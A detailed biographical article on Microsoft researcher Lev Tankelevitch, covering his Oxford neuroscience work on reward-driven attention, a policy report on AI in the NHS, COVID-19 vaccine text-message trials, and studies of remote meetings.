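# Lev Tankelevitch: from cognitive neuroscience at Oxford to Microsoft Research Cambridge

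## Who is Lev Tankelevitch?

Lev Tankelevitch is a behavioural scientist at Microsoft Research Cambridge, in the UK. Tankelevitch studies how people think and act when they work with generative AI (AI systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request), and how to design those systems to help people think more clearly. Before joining Microsoft, Tankelevitch trained in psychology at the University of Toronto and in neuroscience at the University of Oxford, then ran public-policy experiments at the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to public services.

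Lev Tankelevitch is a Senior Researcher at Microsoft, according to the company's profile page, and works on the Blended Reality for Effective Workflows (BREW) team, within the Collaborative Intelligence research theme. The work aims, in the profile's words, to "augment human agency in collaborative work". Tankelevitch approaches this through metacognition, using methods from behavioural science, human-computer interaction and data science.

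### The ideas behind the job

Behavioural science is the study of what people do and why, often through experiments outside the laboratory. Suppose a dentist wants fewer missed appointments. A behavioural scientist would randomly send each patient one of two differently worded reminders, then count how many in each group turn up. People are poor at predicting what will influence them, so asking patients which wording they prefer would be easier but less reliable.

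Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computer systems. For example, its researchers study whether people on a video call can tell who is speaking, and what changes if each voice seems to come from a different place in the room. Much of the work involves building prototypes and watching people use them, so HCI researchers often do both science and design.

Metacognition is monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. For example, someone with eight things to buy is monitoring their thinking when they wonder whether they can remember them all, and controlling it when they decide to write a list. Either process can go wrong. A shopper might forget the milk out of overconfidence, or write a list for only two items out of anxiety.

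Working with generative AI makes similar demands, according to Rintel's description in *Sean Rintel* of his research with Tankelevitch at Microsoft. He says people have to state what they want, judge what comes back, and decide whether to use the tool at all.

Human agency is a person's capacity to form goals and act on them deliberately. It involves more than being free to choose. An employee who attends the same meeting every Tuesday because it is in the calendar could decline it at any time, but may not have thought about its purpose since the first one. Augmenting agency means helping that employee form a goal and act on it, perhaps by running the meeting differently or cancelling it. Metacognition matters here because people can hardly pursue a goal deliberately without checking whether they have one.

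### The laboratory, the theme and the team

The Cambridge laboratory dates from 1997. According to *About Microsoft Research*, an entry in Cambridge Wireless's directory of members, it works on subjects including machine learning, computer systems, privacy and user experience, and collaborates closely with Microsoft's product teams. The laboratory also draws on fields outside computer science. Abigail Sellen, introduced as its director on Microsoft Research's podcast *Ideas* in 2024, is a social scientist by training and a specialist in human-computer interaction.

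The laboratory's themes group researchers and projects around broad subjects. In what appears to be a description of Collaborative Intelligence, Microsoft Research noted that the pandemic had sped up a shift to working together through technology, and that algorithms were playing a growing part in how people connect and produce knowledge. Given these changes, the researchers wanted to build technology that develops people's abilities, connects them, and suits different ways of working. They worked with the product teams behind Excel and Microsoft Teams. Their disciplines included behavioural science as well as machine learning, programming languages and hardware engineering, so Tankelevitch's background was less unusual there than it might seem.

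The theme's name, Collaborative Intelligence, is probably out of date. In November 2025 the laboratory created a page for a new theme, Microsoft Research's *People-Centric AI* (2025), and Tankelevitch is one of its eleven researchers. It is unclear whether the new theme replaced Collaborative Intelligence or overlaps with it, but their aims are similar. The new theme aims to develop knowledge, AI models and products that "enable human agency and skill", support creativity and collaboration, and represent different groups of people fairly. Its projects range from AI for making video games to ways of showing where digital content came from.

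BREW's name also seems to have fallen out of use. Microsoft Research now presents the research on meetings under the title *Intentional Meetings* (2020), on a page it revised as recently as March 2026. The code for that page's main heading still contains the label "BREW-topofpage", and an older Microsoft Research page, *Understanding Virtual & Hybrid Meetings*, links at the top to "BREW Past Projects". The team probably kept its subject and changed its name, though this is an inference from the web pages, where Microsoft doesn't state it.

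Meetings matter to Microsoft because its 2023 annual report on work trends ranked ineffective meetings as the top obstacle to productivity, followed by a lack of clear goals and too many meetings. The Cambridge researchers have therefore studied goals before, during and between meetings. Their earlier subjects included multitasking during calls, cartoon and realistic avatars, and "hybrid" meetings, in which some people share a room and others join by video. Microsoft Research earlier described the project as combining behavioural research, which draws on surveys, interviews, interventions and telemetry (automatic records of how people use software), with building prototypes to explore new ways of meeting.

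Intentional Meetings is part of a larger project, Tools for Thought, which is itself part of People-Centric AI. Microsoft Research explains the concern behind Tools for Thought on Rintel's profile page. Much AI research aims to complete tasks for people, and such AI may affect how people think, learn, build skills and use their expertise. The project's members want to help researchers and developers imagine AI that helps people think better. Tankelevitch's interest in metacognition fits Tools for Thought more obviously than a name like "Blended Reality", which suits the older studies of avatars and hybrid rooms.

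The renaming does not cast doubt on Tankelevitch's post. Microsoft Research's publication list includes an April 2026 paper with him as first author, presented at CHI, the main annual conference in human-computer interaction. In July 2026, Microsoft still displayed his profile with the title of Senior Researcher. There has been no sign since then that he has moved, but no new confirmation that he remains in the post.

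### Education

Tankelevitch's first degree was a BSc in Psychology Research at the University of Toronto, with research on visual perception and attention in the ageing population. These details come from *Lev Tankelevitch*, a second page with the same title as the Microsoft profile, which Tankelevitch wrote for an Oxford neuroimaging website while working on the doctorate. Psychologists use "attention" to mean selection. The eyes take in far more than the brain can process fully, so some of it gets priority and the rest goes largely unnoticed.

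Tankelevitch then did an MSc in Neuroscience at Oxford. The course included research placements in different laboratories, and Tankelevitch did one with Mark Walton and another with Matthew Rushworth.

In the rotation with Walton, Tankelevitch studied the role of dopamine in action initiation, the step from being able to do something to starting to do it. Dopamine is a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another, and researchers have long linked it with both reward and movement. The subject is not closely related to vision, but it introduced Tankelevitch to the brain mechanisms behind motivation.

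With Rushworth, Tankelevitch returned to attention, specifically top-down control of attention in the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that handles sight. "Top-down" means that attention is directed by the person's goals. For example, someone looking for a friend in a red coat on a crowded platform will start to notice other red things too. A camera flash, by contrast, draws the eye whatever the person was trying to do.

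Tankelevitch then stayed at Oxford for a doctorate (DPhil) in neuroscience, working in both the Attention Group under Mark Stokes and Rushworth's Decision and Action Lab. Tankelevitch wanted to know how rewards change what people look at, and whether a shape or sign that has brought a reward in one setting keeps attracting attention in another, where it earns nothing. The Oxford page gives the everyday example of the McDonald's golden arches, which people find alluring because they have learned to associate them with gratifying food. Tankelevitch varied both the size and the probability of the reward, since a small certain reward and a large unlikely one may affect attention differently.

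To follow this in the brain, Tankelevitch used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond from outside the head, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. MEG is good for timing brain activity and fMRI for locating it. The Microsoft profile describes the doctorate as research on "the interaction between reinforcement learning and attention". Reinforcement learning here means how people and animals learn from reward which things are worth pursuing, though computer scientists use the same name for a family of methods for training machines.

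Tankelevitch writes on a personal website of looking for ways throughout the PhD to engage people outside science, through public events, film and interactive visualisations. The site also mentions policy research on sleep health and on the use of AI in healthcare. Tankelevitch does not date these projects there, so it is unclear from the site how far the interest in policy overlapped with the neuroscience.

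### From Oxford to Microsoft

The order of Tankelevitch's career is clear, but most of the dates are not. Tankelevitch's pages at Microsoft and Oxford give no year for any degree or for the start of any job, and the year of the doctoral thesis is undocumented. The best evidence for dating the doctorate is a trial protocol, *Using text messages to boost COVID-19 vaccination appointment booking and vaccination rates* (Kane, Behrendt, Tagliaferri and colleagues, 2021). The version dated 27 May 2021 lists Tankelevitch as a Research Advisor at the Behavioural Insights Team with all three degrees, including the DPhil, so Tankelevitch had the doctorate by then.

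The earliest computing papers on Tankelevitch's page in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, date from 2023.

| When | Stage | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|
| Before Oxford | BSc in Psychology Research, Toronto | Order clear, year unknown |
| After Toronto | MSc in Neuroscience, Oxford | Order clear, year unknown |
| By 27 May 2021 | DPhil in Neuroscience, Oxford | Latest possible date only, from Kane and colleagues |
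| 27 May 2021 | Research Advisor, Behavioural Insights Team | Documented for that day; start and end unknown |
| Between 27 May 2021 and some time in 2023 | Move to Microsoft | Bounded, not documented |
| 2023 | First computing papers | Documented on dblp |
| April 2026 | First author of a paper at CHI | Documented by Microsoft Research |
| July 2026 | Senior Researcher, Microsoft Research Cambridge | Documented on the Microsoft profile |

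Tankelevitch may have joined Microsoft in the second half of 2021 or in 2022, though this is partly guesswork. The 2023 papers include two conference papers on sound in video meetings, one of them written with Rintel, and a preprint (a paper made public before formal publication) that measures how effective and inclusive remote meetings are. One of the conference papers appeared at CHI, where review takes months, so the experiments for that paper almost certainly took place in 2022 or earlier. The estimated start date assumes that Tankelevitch did this research as a Microsoft employee, but dblp doesn't list employers, and people who collaborate on a company's research don't always work for it.

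Publication dates don't reliably show where someone was working. In 2023, the same year as the papers on video meetings, Tankelevitch and sixteen others also published an article in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* that offers ten rules for a supportive laboratory environment. It appeared at least a year and a half after Tankelevitch was working on public policy.

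## What did the Oxford research find about reward and attention?

Things that used to earn people money still draw their attention after the rewards stop. Tankelevitch, Spaak and colleagues (2020), in *Previously Reward-Associated Stimuli Capture Spatial Attention*, used MEG to find out when this preference appears in the brain. Past reward affected where attention went from about a quarter of a second after an object appeared, but they found no sign that it changed how the visual cortex first registered the object. Many experiments support the effect of past reward on attention, but researchers still disagree about how the brain produces it.

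Tankelevitch's co-authors were Eelke Spaak and the two doctoral group leaders, Matthew Rushworth and Mark Stokes.

### Value-driven attentional capture

Psychologists traditionally explained attention by a person's goals and by how much an object stands out from its surroundings. Past reward also affects attention, in ways that neither explanation covers. *Selection history* (Failing and Theeuwes, 2017) describes a 2011 experiment by Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis in which participants first searched for red or green circles, and one colour usually paid more than the other. They then searched for the odd shape out, for no payment, and were told to ignore colour. They took longer when one of the other shapes had the colour that used to pay more, even though the target stood out more than that shape did.

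This is value-driven attentional capture, in which something once paired with reward draws attention even when it no longer matters. The effect can last for months after the payments stop, and new rewards can also strengthen it. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2013), in *Reward predictions bias attentional selection*, found that the previously rewarded colours distracted people most when the reward they had just received and the one they expected next were both high.

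One explanation is that learning strengthens the visual cortex's response to the rewarded object, which then draws attention because it registers more strongly from the start. Neuroscientists call this the plasticity account, after the brain's capacity to change with experience. Alternatively, the visual cortex may register the object as before, and a signal from elsewhere in the brain then draws attention to it. Both explanations predict the same slow responses, so researchers can't tell them apart from behaviour alone, but they differ in when reward should affect brain activity.

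Researchers had already used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, to study timing. Woodman (2026) explains in *Visual attention* that they name the responses by whether they are positive or negative and by their order or timing. The P1 is the first positive peak, roughly a tenth of a second after something appears, and researchers usually take it as a sign of early visual processing. The N2pc is a negative response at the back of the head that starts at about 200 milliseconds (ms). It is stronger on the side opposite the object and indicates that attention has moved to that object. A larger P1 for formerly rewarded objects would favour the plasticity account, while a larger N2pc with an unchanged P1 would suggest that reward acts later. By 2020, studies had produced evidence for both.

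### The experiment

Tankelevitch and colleagues recruited 37 people and analysed data from 30. They excluded one who could not follow the instructions and six whose recordings contained too much interference.

Participants first learned what ten coloured shapes were worth by repeatedly choosing between two of them. Two shapes paid 250 points, two paid 25 and six paid nothing, with 1,000 points worth £1. The values never changed, and after each choice the screen showed what both shapes would have paid. Participants learned the values well, winning £44.67 on average out of a possible £48.

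Participants earned nothing in the second task, and the researchers told them so. Two of the earlier shapes appeared, one on each side of a central cross. After 0, 500 or 1,000 ms, a small striped patch appeared inside each shape for 200 ms. The stripes in one patch, the target, were exactly vertical or horizontal, and those in the other were slanted. Participants had to report whether the target was vertical or horizontal. The shapes did not predict where the target would appear.

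Suppose a blue star used to be worth 250 points and a green cross nothing. In a congruent trial, the star appears on the left and the cross on the right. Half a second later, vertical stripes appear inside the star and slanted ones inside the cross. The participant's attention has probably already gone to the star, so they see the vertical stripes quickly and press the button. In an incongruent trial, the star is on the left again, but the vertical stripes appear inside the cross. Attention has to move to the other side first, which takes time. Participants keep their eyes on the centre throughout, so the delay comes from moving attention rather than the eyes.

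The delay also lets the brain recordings capture half a second or more of the response to the old shapes alone, before the target complicates the signal.

Reaction times differed more between congruent and incongruent trials with high-reward shapes than with low-reward ones (p = 0.006, meaning an effect at least this large would arise about six times in a thousand if reward made no difference). Compared with trials in which neither shape had ever been rewarded, people responded faster when the target was inside a high-reward shape and slower when it was on the other side. Low-reward shapes had no reliable effect.

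The length of the delay did not detectably change this pattern in reaction times. The effect also did not fade reliably over 1,800 unpaid trials, although that may not hold for other tasks. *The persistence of value-driven attention capture is task-dependent* (Milner, MacLean and Giesbrecht, 2023) bases the conclusion in its title on five experiments.

### Reading attention from magnetic fields

To follow attention in the recordings, the researchers used decoding, which means working out from brain activity what a person is seeing. For example, they tested how clearly they could tell from the magnetic pattern at each moment whether the formerly rewarded shape was on the left or the right.

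They first condensed the signals from 204 sensors into 70 measurements. Using four-fifths of the trials, they then calculated the average pattern for "left" and the average pattern for "right", and compared each remaining trial with both. They rotated the groups so that every trial had its turn. The comparison relied on Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far apart two patterns are that allows for noise:

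$$D(x,\mu)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the pattern on the new trial and $\mu$ is the average pattern for one side. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies from trial to trial and how far the measurements vary together. Using its inverse gives noisy measurements less weight and avoids counting shared noise twice. The decoding score for a trial is its distance from the wrong side's average minus its distance from the right one's:

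$$\text{score}=D(x,\mu_{\text{other}})-D(x,\mu_{\text{own}})$$

An invented example with two measurements instead of 70 shows how this works. Suppose the first measurement typically varies by 2 units and the second by 1, independently of each other. The average pattern is (10, 5) for left and (2, 1) for right. A new trial, with the shape on the left, gives (8, 5). Its distance from the left average is

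$$\sqrt{(-2/2)^2+(0/1)^2}=1$$

and its distance from the right average is

$$\sqrt{(6/2)^2+(4/1)^2}=5.$$

The score is 5 − 1 = 4, so the trial looks much more like "left". The gap of 6 on the noisy measurement affected the score less than the gap of 4 on the steady one.

Left and right differ in the same way for high-reward and low-reward shapes, so if the scores are higher for high-reward shapes, the difference must come from what people had learned about the shapes.

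### What the recordings showed

The scores for location were higher for high-reward shapes from about 260 ms after the shapes appeared. The difference emerged first around the right posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that helps direct attention, and then in visual areas. Between roughly 350 and 410 ms, the difference was larger in people whose reaction times showed stronger capture, with a correlation of about 0.5.

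The researchers also decoded identity, for example which of the two high-reward shapes was on the screen. This tests the plasticity account more directly, because a strengthened response in the visual cortex might well make the shapes easier to tell apart. They could decode identity from about 125 ms, but no better for high-reward shapes than for low-reward ones and, if anything, slightly worse.

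The conventional measures gave consistent results. Past reward had no detectable effect on the magnetic counterpart of the P1, but it enlarged the magnetic counterpart of the N2pc, both with a delay before the target (p = 0.037) and without one (p = 0.025). Tankelevitch and colleagues concluded that attentional capture can occur without changes in early cortical processing.

### How much can a null result show?

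Failing to find an early effect doesn't show that there was none, especially in a study of 30 people. Based on a rough calculation from the published statistics, the effect of reward on the P1 in the trials with a delay was about 0.1 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.25 to 0.5. The effect on the N2pc was about 0.4, which falls inside that range, so the P1 data alone can't rule out an early effect as large as the later one. The identity results make a large early effect less likely, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

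The correlation with behaviour needs similar caution. The researchers calculated that 30 people gave them an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. With a sample of that size, they would often miss weaker correlations, and those that reached significance would tend to be overestimates.

High-reward shapes affected reaction times even when the target appeared at the same moment as the shapes. Tankelevitch and colleagues note that a value signal would probably have to act within about 200 ms to produce this effect, and the one they found came too late. An earlier signal is probably involved, but MEG may be poorly suited to detecting it. MEG is relatively insensitive to structures deep in the brain, including the tail of the caudate nucleus and the superior colliculus, which belong to a circuit that rapidly turns attention towards rewarding objects. It is also less sensitive than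 EEG to currents that point straight out towards the scalp. Its spatial resolution in this study was too coarse to identify which part of the parietal cortex was involved. The conclusion is therefore best limited to the cortex, since reward may have an early effect deeper in the brain.

The experiment dealt better with another possible objection, that people look at whatever they have often chosen before, regardless of reward, because participants chose high-reward and low-reward shapes about equally often. Each learning session had 96 choices between high-reward and low-reward shapes, 96 between high-reward and worthless shapes, and 192 between low-reward and worthless shapes, so someone who always picked the better shape would choose high-reward and low-reward shapes 192 times each.

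However, this control does not account for players' practice at rejecting low-reward shapes. These shapes appeared 288 times per session, and a good player rejected them a third of the time. Failing and Theeuwes describe experiments in which people later found it easier to ignore shapes that they had earned rewards for ignoring. This practice may likewise have made the low-reward shapes attract less attention, making the effect of reward look somewhat larger than it was.

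The earlier studies that did find a larger P1 are harder to dismiss. Hickey, Chelazzi and Theeuwes found it for a colour that had brought a high reward on the previous trial. MacLean and Giesbrecht found it up to seven days after training. Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest that early effects may appear only when the rewarded object matters to the current task, or recently did. In the first study, the rewarded colour kept switching between target and distractor. In the second, the effect occurred only when the rewarded object drew attention towards the target.

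This explanation is reasonable, but the Oxford data only partly support it. The shapes mattered a great deal in the learning task, where people chose between them for money. Even then, reward had no effect on identity decoding, and its effect on location decoding began at about 184 ms, later than a typical P1.

A third early result, from a learning experiment by Luque and colleagues, is now less certain. *The reward positivity is insensitive to reinforcer devaluation*, an EEG study meant to replicate it, found no significant P1 difference between a food reward that people had just eaten their fill of and one they had not. The two experiments reduced the value of their rewards in different ways, so the second does not directly refute the first.

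### The plasticity account since 2020

Later research has not settled the dispute over whether reward has early effects. In *Differential effects of intra-modal and cross-modal reward value on perception* (2023), Vakhrushev, Cheng and colleagues cite the Oxford study as an exception to the evidence for early effects, and report an early effect of their own. They recorded EEG from 36 people who judged the tilt of a striped patch with a coloured ring over it. Rings in the colour that had brought a higher reward changed the brain's response at 90 to 120 ms, well before the Oxford effect.

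But the response became smaller, although the researchers had predicted a larger one. The result was also only just significant (p = 0.04) and came from an analysis they had not planned. Because the ring and the patch appeared together, the smaller response may partly reflect poorer processing of the patch. The delay in the Oxford experiment avoids that ambiguity.

Meyer, Hopfinger and colleagues (2024), in *From learned value to sustained bias*, offer more direct support for plasticity. They scanned 27 people with fMRI while the participants learned which colour was rewarded, and after it no longer was. They looked at the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward. As the plasticity account predicts, people whose striatum responded more strongly to the rewarded colour during learning showed more activity in visual and parietal areas when they saw that colour later.

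The visual cortex responded more to the formerly rewarded colour than to colours that participants had never searched for, but a whole-brain analysis found no such difference between the rewarded colour and one they had searched for without pay. Attention could also explain the stronger response. If reward simply directed attention to the colour, activity in visual areas would rise too, and fMRI is too slow to separate an early response from a later one.

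Another fMRI study, *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, found that photographs that predicted real food produced more visual brain activity than identical photographs that did not. The paper interprets this as evidence that learning changes the sensory response itself. However, these photographs still predicted a reward, while value-driven capture concerns objects that no longer do.

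Other EEG results fit a later effect better. *Reward History and Statistical Learning Independently Impact Attention Search* reports a larger N2pc for distractors linked with reward, as the Oxford research did. But with photographs of natural scenes, *Suppressive Control of Incentive Salience in Real-World Human Vision* found signs that, at around the same stage, people selected such distractors less strongly than neutral ones, perhaps because they were actively suppressing them.

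*Task-related modulation of event-related potentials does not reflect changes to sensory representations* also lends some support to the Oxford team's interpretation of their location result, but only by analogy, because it concerned task demands rather than past reward. Decoding generally improves from about 200 ms for whatever a task makes relevant, and the paper argues that this need not mean the sensory response itself has changed.

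The most recent evidence concerns how people learn these associations. Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues (2026), in *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture*, tested 153 people on a search task in which a distractor's colour determined how much they could win. Some occasionally had to report the distractor's colour, and others its location. Only those who reported colour showed reliable capture. People may therefore need to attend to the rewarded feature to learn the association, and the Oxford task made them do so by having them choose between the shapes. The researchers suggest that this attention helps strengthen the brain's representation of the feature, as the plasticity account holds, but they measured only behaviour.

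## How did Tankelevitch move from neuroscience into human-computer interaction?

Tankelevitch came to human-computer interaction through health policy. While still at Oxford, Tankelevitch led a report on how Britain's National Health Service (NHS) should adopt AI. Then, at the Behavioural Insights Team, Tankelevitch helped test text messages inviting people in England to have a COVID-19 vaccine. Tankelevitch's next papers were about remote and hybrid meetings. Tankelevitch does not seem to have publicly explained the moves from neuroscience to policy and then to Microsoft.

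### Advancing AI in the NHS

In 2017 Tankelevitch joined Polygeia, a student-driven health think tank, and led a five-person team studying AI in British healthcare. He set the project's scope, interviewed experts and edited the team's drafts into a 60-page report. *Advancing AI in the NHS* (Tankelevitch, Ahn and colleagues, 2018) contains 20 recommendations on subjects ranging from data sharing to legal liability.

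In 2018, most medical AI programs did one narrow task, such as looking for signs of disease in a scan, and some did it badly. The team cited a study in which three of four smartphone apps for detecting skin cancer wrongly classed almost a third of melanomas as no cause for concern.

A diagnostic program usually affects a patient only through someone who reads its output and decides what to do, whereas a pacemaker acts on the body directly. Tankelevitch and colleagues therefore treated the user's understanding as part of how well a product works. They defined interpretability as the user's ability to understand how an algorithm reached a decision, well enough to judge its output. Publishing the code would not achieve this, because a doctor would learn nothing useful from it about the patient in front of them.

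Suppose a radiologist sees nothing wrong in a chest x-ray, but a program reports a 90% chance of cancer. If the program gives only that figure, the radiologist has to either defer to it or ignore it. If it also highlights the part of the image that most affected the result, the radiologist can look there again, and may find a faint shadow they had missed or a shirt button that caused a false alarm.

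The team had this kind of problem in mind when they wrote that "black-box" systems, whose workings the user can't follow, force health professionals to "blindly trust or distrust their output". They connected this to who is responsible for a mistake. If the doctor is legally responsible, the doctor needs to understand the output well enough to combine it with medical knowledge. If a product is supposed to be safe whether or not the doctor understands it, it needs stricter testing, and the manufacturer takes on some of the responsibility.

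"Force" is a little too strong. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, without knowing exactly how, and a program's track record could justify trust in the same way. The team partly accepted this, since they discussed industry guidelines under which less interpretable products need more testing. But a radiologist sometimes needs an explanation to tell whether the program is wrong about a particular x-ray, which a good track record can't show.

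In the report, usability means how easy and efficient a product is to use and how well it fits into clinical routine. This depends on the user and the setting. A surgeon in the middle of an operation may have no time to weigh probabilities, and a patient at home needs a different explanation than a surgeon or radiologist does.

The team therefore recommended that research institutes, universities and companies develop ways to make medical algorithms interpretable and check whether they are, with help from cognitive scientists and ethnographers as well as doctors and AI experts. They asked developers and NHS buyers to make usability a top priority. They also wanted Health Education England, the body then responsible for training NHS staff, to expand training in AI and set standards of competence for each role.

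The team based the report on published work and interviews, not its own experiments. It made a reasonable case that doctors need explanations, but could not establish which explanations help doctors make better decisions.

### The report in Parliament

Daniel Zeichner, the MP for Cambridge, wrote the foreword and invited the team to launch the report at Westminster in November 2018. The audience included MPs, parliamentary staff and representatives of NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT systems.

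The team had already sent interim findings to a parliamentary inquiry. *Algorithms in decision-making*, published by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in May 2018, cites Polygeia's evidence at least twice. One passage is about using AI to track outbreaks of infectious disease. The other reports Polygeia's worry that some NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, would fall behind because they were slower to replace paper records with digital ones. Neither passage is about interpretability or usability.

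The Committee cited evidence from well over a year before the Westminster launch. According to *The Debate about Algorithms*, an article from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, the inquiry opened on 28 February 2017 and ended early when MPs voted that April for a general election. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee lists Polygeia's submission among those its predecessor received before the election.

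The finished report then quotes the Committee's sentence about uneven digitisation without mentioning that the Committee had taken the point from Polygeia. A reader could easily mistake the quotation for independent support.

### Two trials of vaccine invitations

By May 2021, Tankelevitch was working at the Behavioural Insights Team on the texts the NHS sent people when they became eligible for a COVID-19 vaccine. England was offering the vaccines in order of age, oldest first. Officials expected younger adults to be less keen, and wanted to know whether different wording would persuade more of them to get vaccinated.

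*Nationwide demonstration of improved COVID-19 vaccination uptake through behavioural reminders* (Behrendt, Tagliaferri et al., 2025) reports two randomised controlled trials of text reminders, one with 1,825,937 people aged 40–44 and the other with 2,174,064 people aged 24–29. Tankelevitch is the third of nine authors. The Behavioural Insights Team led the design and analysis, and NHS England sent the texts.

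The trial in the older group compared eight texts, a control and seven alternatives, each sent to a different group. The trial protocol, *Using text messages to boost COVID-19 vaccination appointment booking and vaccination rates*, explains that the alternatives drew on research into why people do or don't get vaccinated. One stressed how convenient the appointments were, and another appealed to social norms. The researchers first tested the texts on an online panel so that they could drop any that made people less willing to get vaccinated.

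They then reused the three best alternatives in the trial in the younger group and added three new ones that reworded or combined them. The wording appears in a public trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Using text messages to boost COVID-19 vaccine booking rate* (2021). Every text also asked people to book through a link or by calling 119.

| Text in the younger group | Wording |
|---|---|
| Control | "You are now eligible for your free NHS COVID-19 vaccine" |
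| Top of queue | Tells people that they are a priority and have "reached the top of the queue" |
| Front of queue | As above, with "front" in place of "top" |
| Convenience | The control text plus "Choose a time and place that suits you" |
| Reserved | "Your free NHS COVID-19 vaccine is waiting for you" |
| Top of queue + convenience | Both messages together |
| Reserved + convenience | Both messages together |

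Everyone received both a text and the usual letter, so the trials measured the effect of the wording rather than of getting a text at all.

The main outcome was whether people booked an appointment within 72 hours. The researchers also recorded whether people had a first dose within 14 days. They counted everyone the NHS texted, including those who never read the message, because a health service can't make people read its texts.

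The researchers did not ask for people's consent, partly because those who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. An NHS ethics committee approved the plan. Under the protocol, if any version of the text lowered bookings by two percentage points or more, overall or in a particular ethnic group, the NHS would send reminder letters sooner to people who hadn't booked.

"Top of queue" increased vaccination in both age groups. Behrendt and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.02 in each, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.03 in the older group and 1.01 to 1.04 in the younger. The NHS adopted the message before the second result was available. The researchers planned to launch the first trial on 23 April 2021, and by 27 May, according to the protocol of that date, "top of queue" had become the text for everyone newly invited in England.

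### How much is an odds ratio of 1.02?

The odds of vaccination are the number of people who have the vaccine divided by the number who don't. An odds ratio of 1.02 means that the new text raised those odds by 2%. If $p_0$ is the share vaccinated after the control text, the share after the new one is

$$p_1=\frac{1.02\,p_0}{1-p_0+1.02\,p_0}.$$

If 40% of people have the vaccine after the control text, the formula gives 40.5% for the new text. That is a gain of about half a percentage point, or one more vaccination for roughly every 210 texts. The gain is never much larger than this, and it is smaller when few people have the vaccine anyway. A starting rate of 10% gives a gain of less than 0.2 points.

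The confidence interval gives a rough idea of the starting rate, because a trial of a given size measures an odds ratio less precisely when the outcome is rare. If the eight arms in the older group were equal in size, the narrow interval of 1.01 to 1.03 implies that at least about a fifth of people had a first dose within 14 days. By that rough calculation, the gain was between 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points, or 3,000 to 5,000 more vaccinations per million texts. The interval for the younger group is wider and allows for a gain as small as 0.1 percentage points.

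The national rollout was sensible even if the true effect was at the bottom of the range. An effect this small would hardly justify an expensive campaign, but the NHS was going to send a text anyway, and "top of the queue" costs no more to send than "now eligible". The only real expense was the research, which the NHS could spread over millions of invitations.

It's unclear how much of the gain came from additional vaccinations and how much from earlier ones, because a 14-day count can't distinguish people who would never have had the vaccine from people who would have had it in the third week. Earlier doses still help in an epidemic, but less than additional ones.

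Choosing the best of seven texts also tends to exaggerate its effect, because the top performer has usually benefited from chance. The younger group provided a fresh test, and the odds ratio was the same. This also helps with a weakness in the first trial's registration. According to trials.co's *Using Text Messages to Boost COVID-19 Vaccine Booking Rate* (2023), the public record was first posted in August 2023, two years after the trial ended. Registering a trial in advance makes it harder for researchers to choose their outcomes after seeing the data, and they registered the second trial four days before it began.

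### Did vaccine texts keep working?

American research suggests that texts worked best when people had only just become eligible. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* reports that a reminder sent one day after people learned they were eligible raised vaccination by 3.57 percentage points, while in a separate trial a reminder after eight days raised it by 1.06 points. These effects are much larger than the English ones, probably because the American trials tested the effect of sending a reminder, not just of changing its wording.

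Later still, the effect could disappear. *Text message “nudges” that initially increased Covid vaccine uptake were not effective* (Warren, 2022) describes a trial by Nathaniel Rabb and colleagues with 142,428 unvaccinated people in Rhode Island. None of the eight texts they tested increased vaccination compared with no text. Only 2% of the people who received no text had the vaccine by the end of the study.

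The Rhode Island trial took place in May and June 2021, almost the same time as the English ones, so timing alone can't explain the difference. But everyone in Rhode Island had been eligible for five weeks when the trial started. Presumably, many of the people who wanted a vaccine had already had one, and those who remained were harder to persuade. In England, the texts went to people who had just become eligible. The phrase "top of the queue" also makes sense only when people are still waiting their turn, and Behrendt and colleagues limit their recommendation to "relevant contexts".

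In *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues found that text reminders increased uptake of a COVID-19 booster by 21%. The study took place in November 2022, well over a year after the Rhode Island trial, so reminders had not stopped working for good. But these texts offered people an updated vaccine, and having something new to offer may matter more than how long the pandemic has lasted.

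Trials that compared one wording with another are closer to the English research, and they seem at first to contradict it. In *Effect of Text Messaging and Behavioral Interventions on COVID-19 Vaccination Uptake*, Mehta, Mallozzi and colleagues (2022) found no significant advantage for behaviourally informed messages over the usual content among 16,045 people. In a London trial of 88,820 people in May and June 2021, about 27% were vaccinated whichever of three invitations they received.

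However, both trials were too small to show whether wording has a small effect. At a starting rate of 27%, researchers would need roughly 200,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.02. The English trials had about that many or more, assuming equal arms. The smaller trials do make a large effect unlikely, which fits the English result.

Even texts have some drawbacks. Warren says the Rhode Island trial ended a day early because residents complained about receiving too many messages, and officials feared that people would block the sender and miss emergency information. Changing the wording of a text that is going out anyway avoids this problem.

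### From text messages to meetings

The research on meetings brought Tankelevitch into human-computer interaction proper. In *Meeting Effectiveness and Inclusiveness*, a 2023 preprint published in a journal in 2024, Yasaman Hosseinkashi, Tankelevitch and three colleagues studied real remote meetings on a large scale. They measured and tried to predict how effective and inclusive the meetings were, and identified the features most closely associated with these qualities.

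The meeting research resembles the vaccination research in its scale and its use of everyday behaviour, but it is harder to draw conclusions about causes from it. People choose how to run their meetings, whereas the vaccination texts were assigned at random. If short meetings turn out to be more effective, it may be because they are short, or because people set aside less time for easy subjects. An experiment could separate these explanations, but measurements of ordinary meetings usually can't.

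Other studies were about the technology itself. Spatial audio makes the voices on a video call seem to come from different directions. In *Hear We Are* (2023), Kate Nowak, Tankelevitch, John Tang and Rintel found that spatial audio improved people's impressions of turn-taking and of social presence, the feeling of being with others. Such impressions don't show whether a meeting produced better decisions.

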